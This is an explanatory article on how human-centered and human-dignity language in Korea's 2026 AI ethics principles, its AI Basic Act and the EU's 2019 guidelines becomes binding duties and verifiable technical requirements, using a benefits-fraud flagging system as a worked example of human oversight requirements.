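# How human-centered language in national AI policies becomes technical requirements

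## What the phrases mean and what counts as a technical requirement

In government policies, "human-centered AI" means that artificial intelligence (AI) should serve people and leave them in charge. These policies usually also mention human dignity, the worth that every person has, so that no one may treat another merely as a means. Both ideas appear throughout the ethics guidelines that the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and South Korea published in 2019 and 2020. They have since become part of statutes, technical standards, audits and purchasing rules. Companies then have to spend time and money on them, because developers must build something, test it and keep records.

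Two examples show how far a human-centered phrase can be from a technical requirement. Under the ethics principles that South Korea's government announced in August 2026, AI should support human judgment and not replace it, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*. *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for companies under the EU's AI Act, has a clause on testing under which the provider "shall define and document testing plans and test procedures". These must include numerical limits, or some other verifiable measure, for accepting a result.

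A technical requirement states what a product or organisation must do, precisely enough for someone else to check. The European clause is an example, though it deals only with tests and does not mention human judgment. No laboratory could run a test against the Korean sentence as it stands.

### Two sources of "human-centered"

Part of the trouble is that the phrase has two histories, one of them ethical. The Korean government explains dignity by saying that people deserve respect as ends in themselves and not as means to an end. This is close to the philosopher Immanuel Kant's formula in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means.

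Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as a means, and the word "merely" is important. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work but does not wrong the driver, who took the job for their own reasons and can leave it. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it wrongs the lender, who had no chance to agree to what was really happening. Kant also separated price from dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person cannot, so a benefit to many people does not simply cancel a wrong done to one. When an AI system helps make a decision about a person, this raises the questions of whether anyone still owes that person reasons and whether the person can respond. The formula includes no unit of measurement or threshold.

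The other history is ergonomic. In ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the International Organization for Standardization defines human-centered design as an approach that aims "to make interactive systems more usable" by concentrating on how people use them and by applying ergonomic knowledge. The work consists of four activities:

- understanding and specifying the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings
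- specifying what the users require
- producing design solutions
- evaluating those solutions, often with real users, and going back to an earlier activity when the results are poor

ISO adds six principles, including that users take part throughout and that the team covers several disciplines. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it in force.

Suppose a benefits office buys software that flags claims as possible fraud, and a flag can lead the office to suspend a payment. A design team following ISO's method would watch caseworkers handle claims, build a screen, time people using it and change whatever slowed them down. ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The screen might do very well on all three, and a claimant could still lose the payment without ever learning why.

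ISO's drafters recognized some of this. In a note to the definition, they explain that they chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" because the standard also deals with effects on stakeholders who are not typically considered users, though they acknowledge that in practice people often treat the terms as synonyms. ISO counts people who operate a system, use its output or maintain it as users. The claimant does none of these things and is therefore only a stakeholder.

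The two senses can also conflict. An ergonomist would normally treat an extra step on the screen as a defect, but someone worried about claimants may want that step so that the caseworker stops and reads the file. A company can therefore call its product human-centered in good faith, and point to months of user research, but still have done little for the people the policy was meant to help. Conversely, claimants may have a right of appeal while caseworkers struggle with a bad interface.

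### The ladder of instruments

Several kinds of documents and procedures come between a policy phrase and a product feature. They differ in who writes them, whom they bind and what happens if someone breaches them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments, expert groups, international organisations | No one, legally | Criticism at most |
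| Statute | A legislature | The people and organisations it covers | Whatever the statute provides: an order, a fine, removal from the market, sometimes nothing |
| Decree | A government or ministry, under a power in the statute | The same people as the statute | Usually the same as for the statute |
| Official guideline | A regulator or ministry | No one directly | No penalty, but the company may have to explain how else it met the law |
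| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | Whoever adopts it, or is tied to it by a law or contract | Loss of the claim to conform, and of any legal advantage that comes with it |
| Audit | Auditors apply criteria that others wrote | The organisation under audit | A finding of nonconformity, a duty to correct it, perhaps no certificate |
| Contract | Buyer and seller | The parties only | Withheld payment, damages or termination |

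The Korean principles sit at the top. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that "there are no sanctions for not following them", though an industry official told the newspaper that companies have to do these things anyway. Principles can still work indirectly. According to PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a developer forum's introduction to the document, the Korean text describes itself as a voluntary norm that does not replace law, but also as the foundation for later ethics standards and guidelines in each field. Cho's editorial *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'* (2026) attributes the industry's wariness to the possibility that the principles could end up in company checklists and future changes to the law.

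*인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), Korea's official guideline on impact assessment, reproduces Article 35 of the country's AI Basic Act. Under the article, a company must "endeavour" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it offers a product or service using high-impact AI, meaning AI in listed areas that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. This wording obliges companies only to try, but the article also gives them a commercial incentive, because public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. The article leaves the content and method of the assessment to a presidential decree.

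This is why people fight over decrees. In December 2025, the National Human Rights Commission asked for changes to the draft decree that the Ministry of Science and ICT had released under the Act. Korea CSO's *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, a joint statement by civil society groups, backed the Commission and accused the government of favoring industry.

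Companies read guidelines carefully, even though they are not binding, because they come from the authorities that will later enforce the rules, or from bodies close to them. Some are interim; Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), for example, published practical recommendations on human oversight (arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop a system) for use until European standards are ready. The Korean guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, sets out the relevant articles and decree provisions alongside concrete measures, a form to fill in and a self-checklist.

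Most of the precision is in standards, but standards by themselves oblige no one. ISO/IEC (2021), the drafting rules that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, states that the obligation has to come from elsewhere, such as legislation or a contract that refers to the standard. In the EU, once the Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take the product to meet the matching part of the law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but under the CEN-CENELEC draft it must then document and justify its own measures and give objective evidence for each legal requirement.

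Binding force and precise wording thus tend to appear in different documents. The statute is binding but broadly worded. Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, for example, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits. A standard may set exact numerical requirements, but a company may ignore it. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a duty which exists only in law "remains a general principle" until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. Turning a policy phrase into a technical requirement takes a binding law, a precise standard, and a reference that links them.

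An auditor gathers evidence and judges how far an organisation meets existing criteria, so vague criteria lead to a vague audit. A contract can include terms from any other instrument, including a principle that has no legal force of its own. It can also set terms for guarantees, claims and the covering of expenses, which ISO/IEC forbid in their standards.

### Shall, should, can

Standards writers use a few verbs with fixed meanings to show whether a statement is a requirement. Under ISO/IEC rules, "shall" expresses a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or a capability. Drafters use "must" only for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national statute, and may not use it in place of "shall".

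The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may" exhibit adaptiveness after deployment. CEN-CENELEC changed the word to "can" when they copied the definition, because a standards reader would take "may" to mean that the system is permitted to adapt. KAN (2015), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warned that a careless choice of verb leaves unintended room for interpretation.

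Under the same draft, a provider "should consider consultation" with interested parties about fundamental rights before designing a system and again when validating it. This is only a recommendation, so a provider who consults nobody can conform to the clause. An example under the clause adds that for systems that manage or recruit workers "it is essential to consult workers", but examples in a standard create no requirements, however strong their wording. The steps of a proper consultation are in an informative annex, which gives advice and contains nothing a user must do to comply. Read the same way, the newspaper's English version of the Korean sentence, "AI should support human judgment", is also a recommendation.

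ISO/IEC use "shall" for requirements, which they define as "objectively verifiable criteria" from which a user may not deviate and still claim to conform. Drafters may include only requirements that someone can verify. They may not write "sufficiently strong", because two inspectors could disagree about whether a product is, without either being wrong. They also may not specify a product's lifetime if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee does not replace the test. Under similar CEN-CENELEC rules, the requirements a company writes for its own AI system shall be complete, unambiguous, free of conflict with one another, and possible to verify or validate.

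ISO/IEC also prefer performance requirements to design requirements. In their example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, which would exclude a good table with three steel legs. A performance requirement would specify the load the table must bear and let the maker choose the legs. The drafters admit that performance tests can be complicated, slow and expensive.

Human oversight is difficult to write as a verifiable requirement. An inspector can quickly check a design requirement such as "The screen shall have a stop button." A performance requirement such as "The person at the screen notices when the system is wrong" is harder to check because part of the performance happens in that person's head. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives Article 14 as a key example of a duty that traditional compliance testing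 cannot easily handle, since it includes keeping overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A committee under pressure to write something verifiable may well require only the stop button.

### One sentence made checkable

In the benefits office example, the rewriting starts with the policy sentence that AI should support human judgment and not replace it.

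A drafter first has to say who must act and which decision the requirement covers. For example, "The provider shall design the system so that a caseworker decides whether to suspend a payment" gives the provider a duty and identifies the decision left to the caseworker. But a caseworker who clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day may not be deciding anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes, and that nobody should use the human to deflect accountability for what the system does.

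Next, "decides" has to be defined as an event that leaves a record: *The system shall not suspend a payment until a named caseworker has recorded a decision to suspend it.* A tester can try to suspend a payment without that record and see whether the software refuses. This makes it a technical requirement that can pass or fail, although the caseworker with the four hundred clicks would still satisfy it.

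So the caseworker needs information to judge the flag. A technical requirement could read: *Before the caseworker records a decision, the screen shall show the records that raised the flag, and rejecting a flag shall take no more steps than accepting it.* Bisconti and Galisai similarly write that standards can require interfaces that let operators inspect the main decision variables, override the output and record their decisions for audit.

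These are all still design requirements. A performance requirement needs a test and a limit, as in this example with illustrative numbers: *Twenty caseworkers who did not work on the system shall each review fifty flagged claims, ten of which carry a wrong flag. Together they shall reject at least 80 per cent of the wrong flags and accept at least 80 per cent of the right ones.* Without the limit on right flags, caseworkers who rejected everything would pass. The provider has to keep the test plan, the claims, the answers and the software version number so that someone else can repeat the test.

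This last version is far better than the policy sentence for anyone who has to enforce it, but it somewhat changes the subject. "Judgment" now means catching wrong flags, and the claimant appears only as a file. Up to 40 of the 200 wrong flags in the test may get through. Nobody in the ministry chose the 80 per cent threshold, and a general AI standard probably could not supply it either, because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Someone who knows benefits has to pick the number, or the provider picks it alone. Caseworkers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they do in their usual work.

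### Four questions for every rule

Rules on AI come in many formats, and it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

1. Who must act?
2. For whose protection?
3. What evidence shows that they did it?
4. What happens if they did not?

The principles in the Korean sentence apply to everyone, from developers to civil society, and protect people in general. They require no particular evidence, and there are no consequences for ignoring them.

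It is hard to say who must act to ensure oversight. A separate European draft on the subject applies mainly to organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the British standards body's listing, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. In EU law such an organisation is typically the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The caseworker at the screen usually works for the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A provider might do everything right and the office might still give each caseworker twenty seconds per claim. The drafters seem aware of this, since the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, has headings on overload, measures that the deployer carries out and testing for automation bias. The draft was open for public comment in Germany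 until 7 October 2026.

Protection concerns the affected person, meaning anyone whose life, safety or rights a system affects, whether or not they use it. In the benefits example, the requirement protects the claimant only through the caseworker. If the caseworker fails, the clause gives the claimant no explanation and no one to contact.

Evidence can be a test result, a log, a signed assessment or just a policy document, and some of these are much stronger than others. A log shows that the caseworker recorded a decision, but only the test result gives any indication of whether the caseworker was paying attention.

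The consequence of missing a requirement depends almost entirely on which document contains it. If the benefits clause is in a voluntary standard, a provider who misses the 80 per cent threshold can no longer claim to conform, but may not care. If the same clause is in the office's purchase contract, the office can refuse to pay.

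## How Korea's ethics principles became legal duties

The Korean government adopted its first national AI ethics principles in December 2020. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act four years later, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The current principles, which include the sentence about supporting human judgment, followed in August 2026. Companies already had their legal duties by then, so those duties cannot come from the current principles. Anything the law took from ethics principles came mostly from the 2020 version.

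### The wording from 2020 to 2026

The Ministry of Science and ICT and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government research institute, presented the first AI Ethics Standards on 23 December 2020. The standards made "humanity" the highest value, with three basic principles and ten requirements beneath it, according to Han, in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*. Some of the requirements were already close to product specifications. Under "safety", users had to be able to control an AI system when it made errors or infringed on someone's rights. Under "non-infringement", nobody was to use AI for purposes that directly harm people. The ministry promised checklists for developers, suppliers and users.

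In December 2025 the ministry and KISDI set up an advisory committee of nine experts and a working group of eight to rewrite the standards. By then, ministries and agencies had issued many guidelines of their own. Companies could no longer be sure how these related to each other, so the drafters wanted a single text above them, Digital Today reported. They published a draft on 28 May 2026 and took comments until 8 July. The draft the ministry showed at a seminar on 14 August already had the final structure. The government adopted the principles on 24 August after collecting 153 opinions, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026).

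| Version | Core values | Working principles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Respect for human dignity, social public good, technological purposiveness | Human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, solidarity, publicness, non-infringement, accountability, data management, transparency, safety |
| May 2026 draft | Human dignity, common good of society, trustworthiness of technology | Human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, transparency |
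| August 2026 | Human dignity, common good of society, sustainability of humanity | Human-centeredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, transparency |

Several changes between May and August rearranged existing ideas. Sustainability moved up from a principle to a value. The final text no longer lists trustworthiness of technology as a value, and the closest principle to it is reliability, which concerns whether a system performs as it should. Accountability, one of the ten requirements of 2020, was added back.

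The change from "human autonomy" to "human-centeredness" is harder to assess. Most of the content survived. The final text of the principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), describes people as masters of their own lives who judge and choose for themselves, and its notes on human-centeredness carry the tags "agency", "controllability" and "overreliance". But autonomy is something a person has and can lose, while "human-centered" describes a system or a policy. A company can therefore call its system human-centered without establishing whether the claimant or the caseworker in the benefits office still has autonomy.

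Money Today attributes the revision as a whole to the spread of generative AI since 2020 and the disputes it brought over workplace surveillance, job losses, copyright, and AI in hiring and evaluation. It gives no reason for any single change of term. A property of machines may have looked out of place beside two goals for people and society, but that is a guess.

A less noticed change is that the 2026 text has no highest value, as the 2020 standards did. The government now accepts that values or principles may conflict in practice, declines to rank them in advance, and asks the parties to find a balance that suits the situation. For anyone who takes the Kantian account of dignity seriously, this change matters more than the new labels, because on that account dignity may not be traded for a benefit. The practical loss is probably small, since the 2020 ranking had no legal force either.

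### What the principles ask of developers

The notes to the 2026 principles give separate tasks to suppliers, users, and government and society. A "supplier" is anyone who takes part in planning, developing, providing or operating an AI system, or in processing its data. Under human-centeredness, suppliers should:

- design the system to support people's judgment, without exploiting their vulnerabilities or distorting the options they see
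- define which tasks the AI performs, and provide a way for people to check, limit or stop it where necessary
- tell users about the AI's role and limits, and look for design features that encourage overreliance

Some tasks under the other principles are closer to ordinary engineering work. Suppliers should keep records of major decisions and changes, check data, algorithms and outputs for bias, and give people who suffer harm a way to request quick relief. If a decision significantly affects someone's rights or opportunities, the supplier should help that person understand the main reasons for it and set up a procedure for asking about them.

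The principles use verbs of different strength. Under them, AI actors "endeavour" (노력한다) to make human intervention possible when necessary. Only one sentence in the seven principles uses the ordinary Korean form for "must" (해야 한다). That sentence is about reliability, and it requires setting a minimum performance standard that fits the system's purpose and keeping the system at that level. The drafters used their firmest language for a requirement that an engineer could already test, though they left the supplier to set the minimum.

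The notes also state that they should not be read as widening the principles or adding obligations. Choi Woo-seok, a ministry official, told the August seminar that "these are not created to impose regulations" and that further rules would be unnecessary if companies followed the principles properly, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*. But Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, worried that a line about disclosing training data could influence legislation on a question lawmakers had not settled. Under the notes to the final text, suppliers are still asked to give the source of copyrighted works used in training and to explain how they used them.

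### What the Act makes binding

According to the OECD, the National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. Article 1 gives the act's purpose as "to protect human rights and dignity" and improve the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness, in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 3 adds the basic principle that AI should develop "in a direction that promotes safety and reliability", as quoted in CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). Article 3 also provides that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible, but it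 does not specify who must give the explanation.

Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article for a Korean social policy institute, describes the Act as a mixture of a European model based on fundamental rights and an American model based on promoting industry, with somewhat more weight on promotion. The Act's structure supports this description, since the chapter on developing the technology and the industry (Articles 13 to 26) has more articles than the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness (Articles 27 to 36) in the version published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

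Article 27 opens the ethics chapter. It gives the 2026 principles their legal basis, but they remain a voluntary norm. The binding duties start a few articles later and differ in reach:

- Article 31 covers high-impact AI and generative AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on it, and must label generated output.
- Article 32 covers very large systems. In the draft decree the threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training compute, and companies above it had to submit plans for managing risk to the ministry, according to CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies.
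- Article 33 lets a company ask the ministry whether its system counts as high-impact. The company normally decides for itself and does not have to ask.
- Article 34 covers high-impact AI only, and contains the duties on risk management, explanation, user protection, human supervision and records.

The duties closest to "human-centered" apply to a fairly small part of the market. The Act's list of areas for high-impact AI includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loan assessments, transport, student assessment, and public bodies' decisions on matters such as eligibility for services. An AI system that flags claims for a benefits office would be in one of these areas.

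Most of the concerns behind the 2026 principles are not on the list. It includes hiring and evaluation but not copyright or job losses, and it would cover a tool for monitoring workers only if the tool fed into judgments that significantly affect their rights. Overreliance on a general chatbot, a concern the drafters gave its own sentence, leads to little more than a notice that the chatbot is AI.

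### Four layers of rules under Article 34

Article 34 applies to AI business operators. These are companies, individuals or public bodies that either develop and provide AI (developers) or use a developer's AI to offer a product or service (AI-using operators). Each duty is spread over four layers of rules: the Act, the enforcement decree, a ministerial notice and the operator guideline.

The Act lists the measures, and operators must carry them out as the decree specifies. Under Article 27 of the decree (not the Act's Article 27, which covers ethics principles), operators must publish the main points of their risk management and explanation plans, their user protection measures, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system. They may leave out trade secrets. They must keep evidence of their measures for five years.

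The notice sets out what the plans should contain and mostly uses the word "must", but under Article 34(2) of the Act, the minister may only recommend that operators comply with the notice. The operator guideline, which the ministry released on 22 January 2026, breaks the notice into measures, 65 yes-or-no questions and a model form, none of them binding. Nearly all the detail that would tell an engineer what to build is therefore in these two documents. A company may lawfully decline to follow them, although it would still need some way to show that it had met the Act.

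An AI-using operator that buys a system from a developer who has already fulfilled the duties of risk management, explanation and user protection may count those duties as met, provided that it does not make a major change to the system's function. The decree does not extend this to human supervision or records, so the buyer still needs its own supervisor. The ministry considers building a high-impact system on top of a general-purpose model a major change, so a company that does this takes on the duties of a developer.

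### Risk management

Operators must set up and run a risk management plan. The notice calls for a policy and a responsible organisation, both covering the whole life of the system. The ministry's guideline describes the usual cycle of identifying and analysing risks, then eliminating, reducing, monitoring or accepting them, and checking whether the treatment worked. A small company may assign risk management to existing staff, although the ministry recommends keeping them independent of the developers.

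The ministry defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, but the model form has no column for rights. Its two criteria for severity are the amount of money lost and harm to life or body. A company rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 each and adds the two scores. A total of 9 or more is a critical risk, 8 is high, and 5 or 6 is low.

If the benefits software often suspends payments to people entitled to them, a company might still rate severity at 1, because the sums are small and nobody is physically injured. Even with the maximum likelihood score of 5, the total would be 6, a low risk. The company defines its own scale and could add a criterion for rights. The ministry also shows a different matrix, designed for general-purpose AI, in which one of the scores covers respect for human rights and autonomy, but a busy compliance officer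 will probably start with the form.

### Explanation, as far as "technically feasible"

Article 34 of the Act requires operators to establish and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final result, the main criteria it used, and, in outline, its training data, as far as is technically feasible. It does not give anyone a right to an explanation of a particular decision.

Under the notice, operators decide "autonomously" what users need to have explained. In its guideline, the ministry suggests that operators explain the individual decision when a result materially affects a user's rights, and says a general description of the system is enough for minor outputs. An explanation may be a set of reason codes, a list of the factors that affected the result, or a trace that someone else can reproduce. The ministry also suggests setting a deadline, such as 60 days from a written request.

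Neither the Act nor the notice contains a test for what is technically feasible, so the company makes the first judgment. The guideline gives some idea of what the ministry has in mind:

- Companies do not have to explain every ground for a result.
- They can use methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, or Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model most. Where such methods do not work, the ministry's self-check asks about alternatives, so a technical obstacle does not end the duty.
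- A company that uses an open-source model may not know what data went into it. It should then record the type of source, such as public data or data under a third party's licence.
- Developers should write their documentation so that users can understand it, as far as technology *and staffing* allow. The limit in the Act is only technical.

The feasibility limit also depends on which model the company chooses. A lender that scores applicants with a simple points table can explain every decision fully, while one that uses a large neural network can offer only an approximate explanation. The Act does not require the second lender to switch to a simpler model. The notice comes closer, but its provision that operators secure explainability is again a recommendation.

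The ministry includes a sample reply for an imaginary medical product, Med-AI, to someone asking why the AI found a high probability of disease in a patient when other tests disagreed. In the reply, the company points to an unusual shadow on the chest X-ray that resembles patterns in confirmed lung cancer cases, warns that accuracy may drop for rare diseases, and asks the reader to weigh the result against the patient's clinical information. This is quite a good explanation, but it is written to a clinician and mentions the patient only in the third person.

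### User protection

The notice divides this duty into two stages. During development, operators should collect data lawfully and securely, design the system to withstand attacks, and keep testing for risks. Once the system is running, they should monitor it and respond to problems, collect users' opinions and act on them, and have a plan to guarantee users' rights and compensate them for harm.

The ministry expects a developer to build error detection and an emergency stop, check that inputs are valid, and test the system in unusual situations as well as normal ones. It also suggests having outside experts do some of the testing. AI-using operators should set limits that prevent uses the system was not designed for, and they should have at least one channel for complaints.

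The ministry goes further than the Act on users' rights. It says AI-using operators should give users the right to stop using the service, to object and to demand an explanation. When a user objects, a human expert might review the decision, or staff might explain it from the analysis logs. The notice makes a compensation plan a required element, but under the guideline operators need only "endeavour" to introduce one.

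The ministry then divides users into two groups. Group A is directly affected by the AI, which the ministry considers the actual legal meaning of "user". Group B uses the AI without being directly affected by it. The ministry's example is a nuclear plant, where a failure would hurt the public more than the plant's operator. For group B, the ministry wants companies to design protections around affected persons, though it acknowledges that this goes beyond the legal meaning. Companies "must" carry out evaluations in which affected group A users take part, while for group B they should "endeavour" to evaluate the system with the interests of affected persons in mind.

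### Human supervision and records

For human supervision, the notice calls for criteria on when a person steps in, a means of stopping or changing the system, regular checks, and training. How well these controls work is better discussed with the European rules on the same subject.

The records duty requires operators to write down what they did under the other headings, in what the ministry calls a safety and trust document. It adds no new safety measures. Operators should keep the document up to date and show it to users or the minister on request, with trade secrets removed. Companies that already have equivalent internal documents may refer to those.

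### Sixty-nine checks, of which about half survived

The 2026 principles came too late to shape these duties, so the duties must have drawn on the 2020 ethics standards instead. The ministry describes part of this connection in the operator guideline. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), Korea's standards body for information technology, had turned the 2020 standards into a development guide for trustworthy AI with 69 voluntary checks. The ministry used that guide as one of three main references for the operator guideline, along with the EU AI Act and the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST.

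An appendix lists all 69 checks and marks each one as related or unrelated to operators' legal duties. The 35 related checks include those on risk, testing, logging, explanation and human intervention. The 34 unrelated checks include every check on removing bias from training data, the model, the source code and the user interface, such as choosing protected attributes carefully or monitoring bias with a numerical measure. One related check mentions prejudice and discrimination, but it only covers whether the company has a procedure for reporting such problems.

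The ministry says the unrelated checks still matter for trustworthy AI, and that it left them out because they were somewhat too specific to be legal duties. That is a reasonable way to write a statute, but an odder reason to leave checks out of a non-binding guideline, whose purpose is to be specific. The requirement that lost the most content was "respect for diversity", which in 2020 meant minimising bias and discrimination by sex, age, region or race. A company could still find bias through its risk management, since discrimination affects fundamental rights, but none of the 65 questions is directly about whether it has looked for bias.

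### Users and affected persons

The Act defines a user as whoever receives an AI product or service and counts people as affected persons only if the effect on them is significant. Someone who asks a medical chatbot about a symptom can be both. When a hospital uses diagnostic software on a patient, the hospital is the user and the patient is the affected person.

Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of a Korean digital rights institute, regards this as the Act's biggest problem. In *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview with a health-equity journal, she argues that the Act treats hospitals and companies that use AI on other people as users, which lets these organizations escape responsibility. She would give affected persons the right to find out whether a company had trained AI on their data, to opt out, and to demand an explanation. Regulators with powers of investigation would back up demands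 for an explanation.

The text of the Act mostly supports her. Article 31 requires notice to users, and Article 34 requires protection of users. The line between operators and users also leaves out much ordinary business use. A company that makes videos with OpenAI's Sora for its own content is a user and has no operator duties, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026). The gap also appears in the ministry's operator guideline. Under the heading on users' rights, the guideline cites Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which concerns explanations for affected persons, next to a Korean measure that applies only to users.

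Article 3 does mention affected persons, but it doesn't give any company a duty to them. In the guideline's recruitment example, job applicants, as well as the client company, can ask for an explanation or a review. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, people can also refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or demand an explanation of it. The Credit Information Act has similar rules for automated credit scoring.

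The right under privacy law applies only to fully automated decisions. If a caseworker has to confirm each suspension of benefits, the decision is probably no longer fully automated, even if the caseworker confirms four hundred a day. The claimant would then lose that right because of the same human step that makes the system look human-centered. The claimant's rights under the AI Basic Act depend on the role of the office. If the office only uses software that it bought, it is a user, and the software company owes its explanations to the office. If the office counts as an operator that provides an AI service to the public, the claimant might be its user. APC and Jinbonet (2025), a report by digital rights organisations, describes concerns about AI for detecting welfare fraud in Korea.

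The ministry's closest answer is its group B, where it asks companies to consider affected persons although the law does not require it. This concedes that the legal term is too narrow for some systems. The industry group CCIA wanted "user" to mean the final recipient of a service, not a company that builds AI into its own products. That would extend notices beyond the corporate customer to the consumer, but might still miss the patient and the benefits claimant, who never receive an AI service. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues instead that the definitions are already too broad, and asks the National Assembly to limit the Act to AI systems that create new governance problems.

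The non-binding principles cover affected people better than the statute does. Under the principles, people and organisations count as affected even if the effect is indirect or only possible, and the effect may be on their opportunities as well as their rights. Suppliers should tell affected persons, not just users, that AI is in use. The ministry could answer Chang's criticism by adopting the wording of its own principles.

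### Enforcement so far

Article 43 of the Act sets administrative fines of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. They apply to a company that fails to give the notice under Article 31, a foreign company that fails to appoint a required domestic representative, and anyone who ignores an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation. A company without an explanation plan under Article 34 would therefore risk a fine only if it ignored such an order.

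The government is unlikely to enforce these duties soon. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published for comment in November 2025, announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. The day before the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry confirmed the grace period and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The grace period lasts at least through the end of 2026.

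The government promulgated an amendment to the Act on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act came into force. Articles 17-2, 22-2 and 22-3, whose numbers indicate that they were added later, cover help with the cost of using AI products and AI research institutes. The headings of Articles 31 to 35 show no new duty towards affected persons.

Meanwhile, the ministry has mostly been answering questions. Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* reports that the ministry's help desk received 552 inquiries in about ten weeks. At the end of March, the ministry published a casebook built around the 20 most frequent ones.

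## How the EU's guidelines became law and then standards

In Korea, the ministry responsible for the AI Basic Act also wrote the detailed guidance for companies and released it the day the Act took effect. The EU gave the equivalent job to private standards bodies. They finished their first standard for the AI Act in the summer of 2026, two years after legislators adopted the Act, and most of the others are still drafts.

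### The guidelines of 2019

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The experts wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and left lawfulness mostly to existing law. They derived four ethical principles from fundamental rights:

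- respect for human autonomy, so that AI does not coerce, deceive or manipulate people
- prevention of harm, which includes protecting human dignity and people's mental and physical integrity
- fairness, which covers unfair bias but also the chance to contest a decision
- explicability, meaning that companies are open about what a system does and, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people they affect

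The group's account of dignity was close to Kant's. It held that people deserve respect as moral subjects and that nobody should treat them "merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". Software that flags benefit claimants as possible fraudsters sorts and scores people, so here too a lot depends on the word "merely". The experts also thought that some rights, such as dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other goods. The Korean principles of 2026 contain no such exception.

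Developers could use one part of the guidelines, a list of seven requirements (such as transparency and accountability) with a draft checklist attached. More than 350 organisations and individuals took part in a trial of the checklist, and in July 2020 the EU's expert group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). A company answers the questions about its own system. ALTAI has no pass mark, and nobody outside the company has to see the answers.

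One of the more concrete questions was whether the company had provided a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The voluntary question became a legal duty almost word for word, probably because it was already about a product feature.

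### What the AI Act kept

In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) traces the Act partly to the expert group's work. The Act also draws on product safety law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

The seven requirements appear together only in recital 27. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Recital 27 describes the seven requirements as non-binding and adds that developers should apply them "when possible". Finding out what became binding means looking for each requirement separately.

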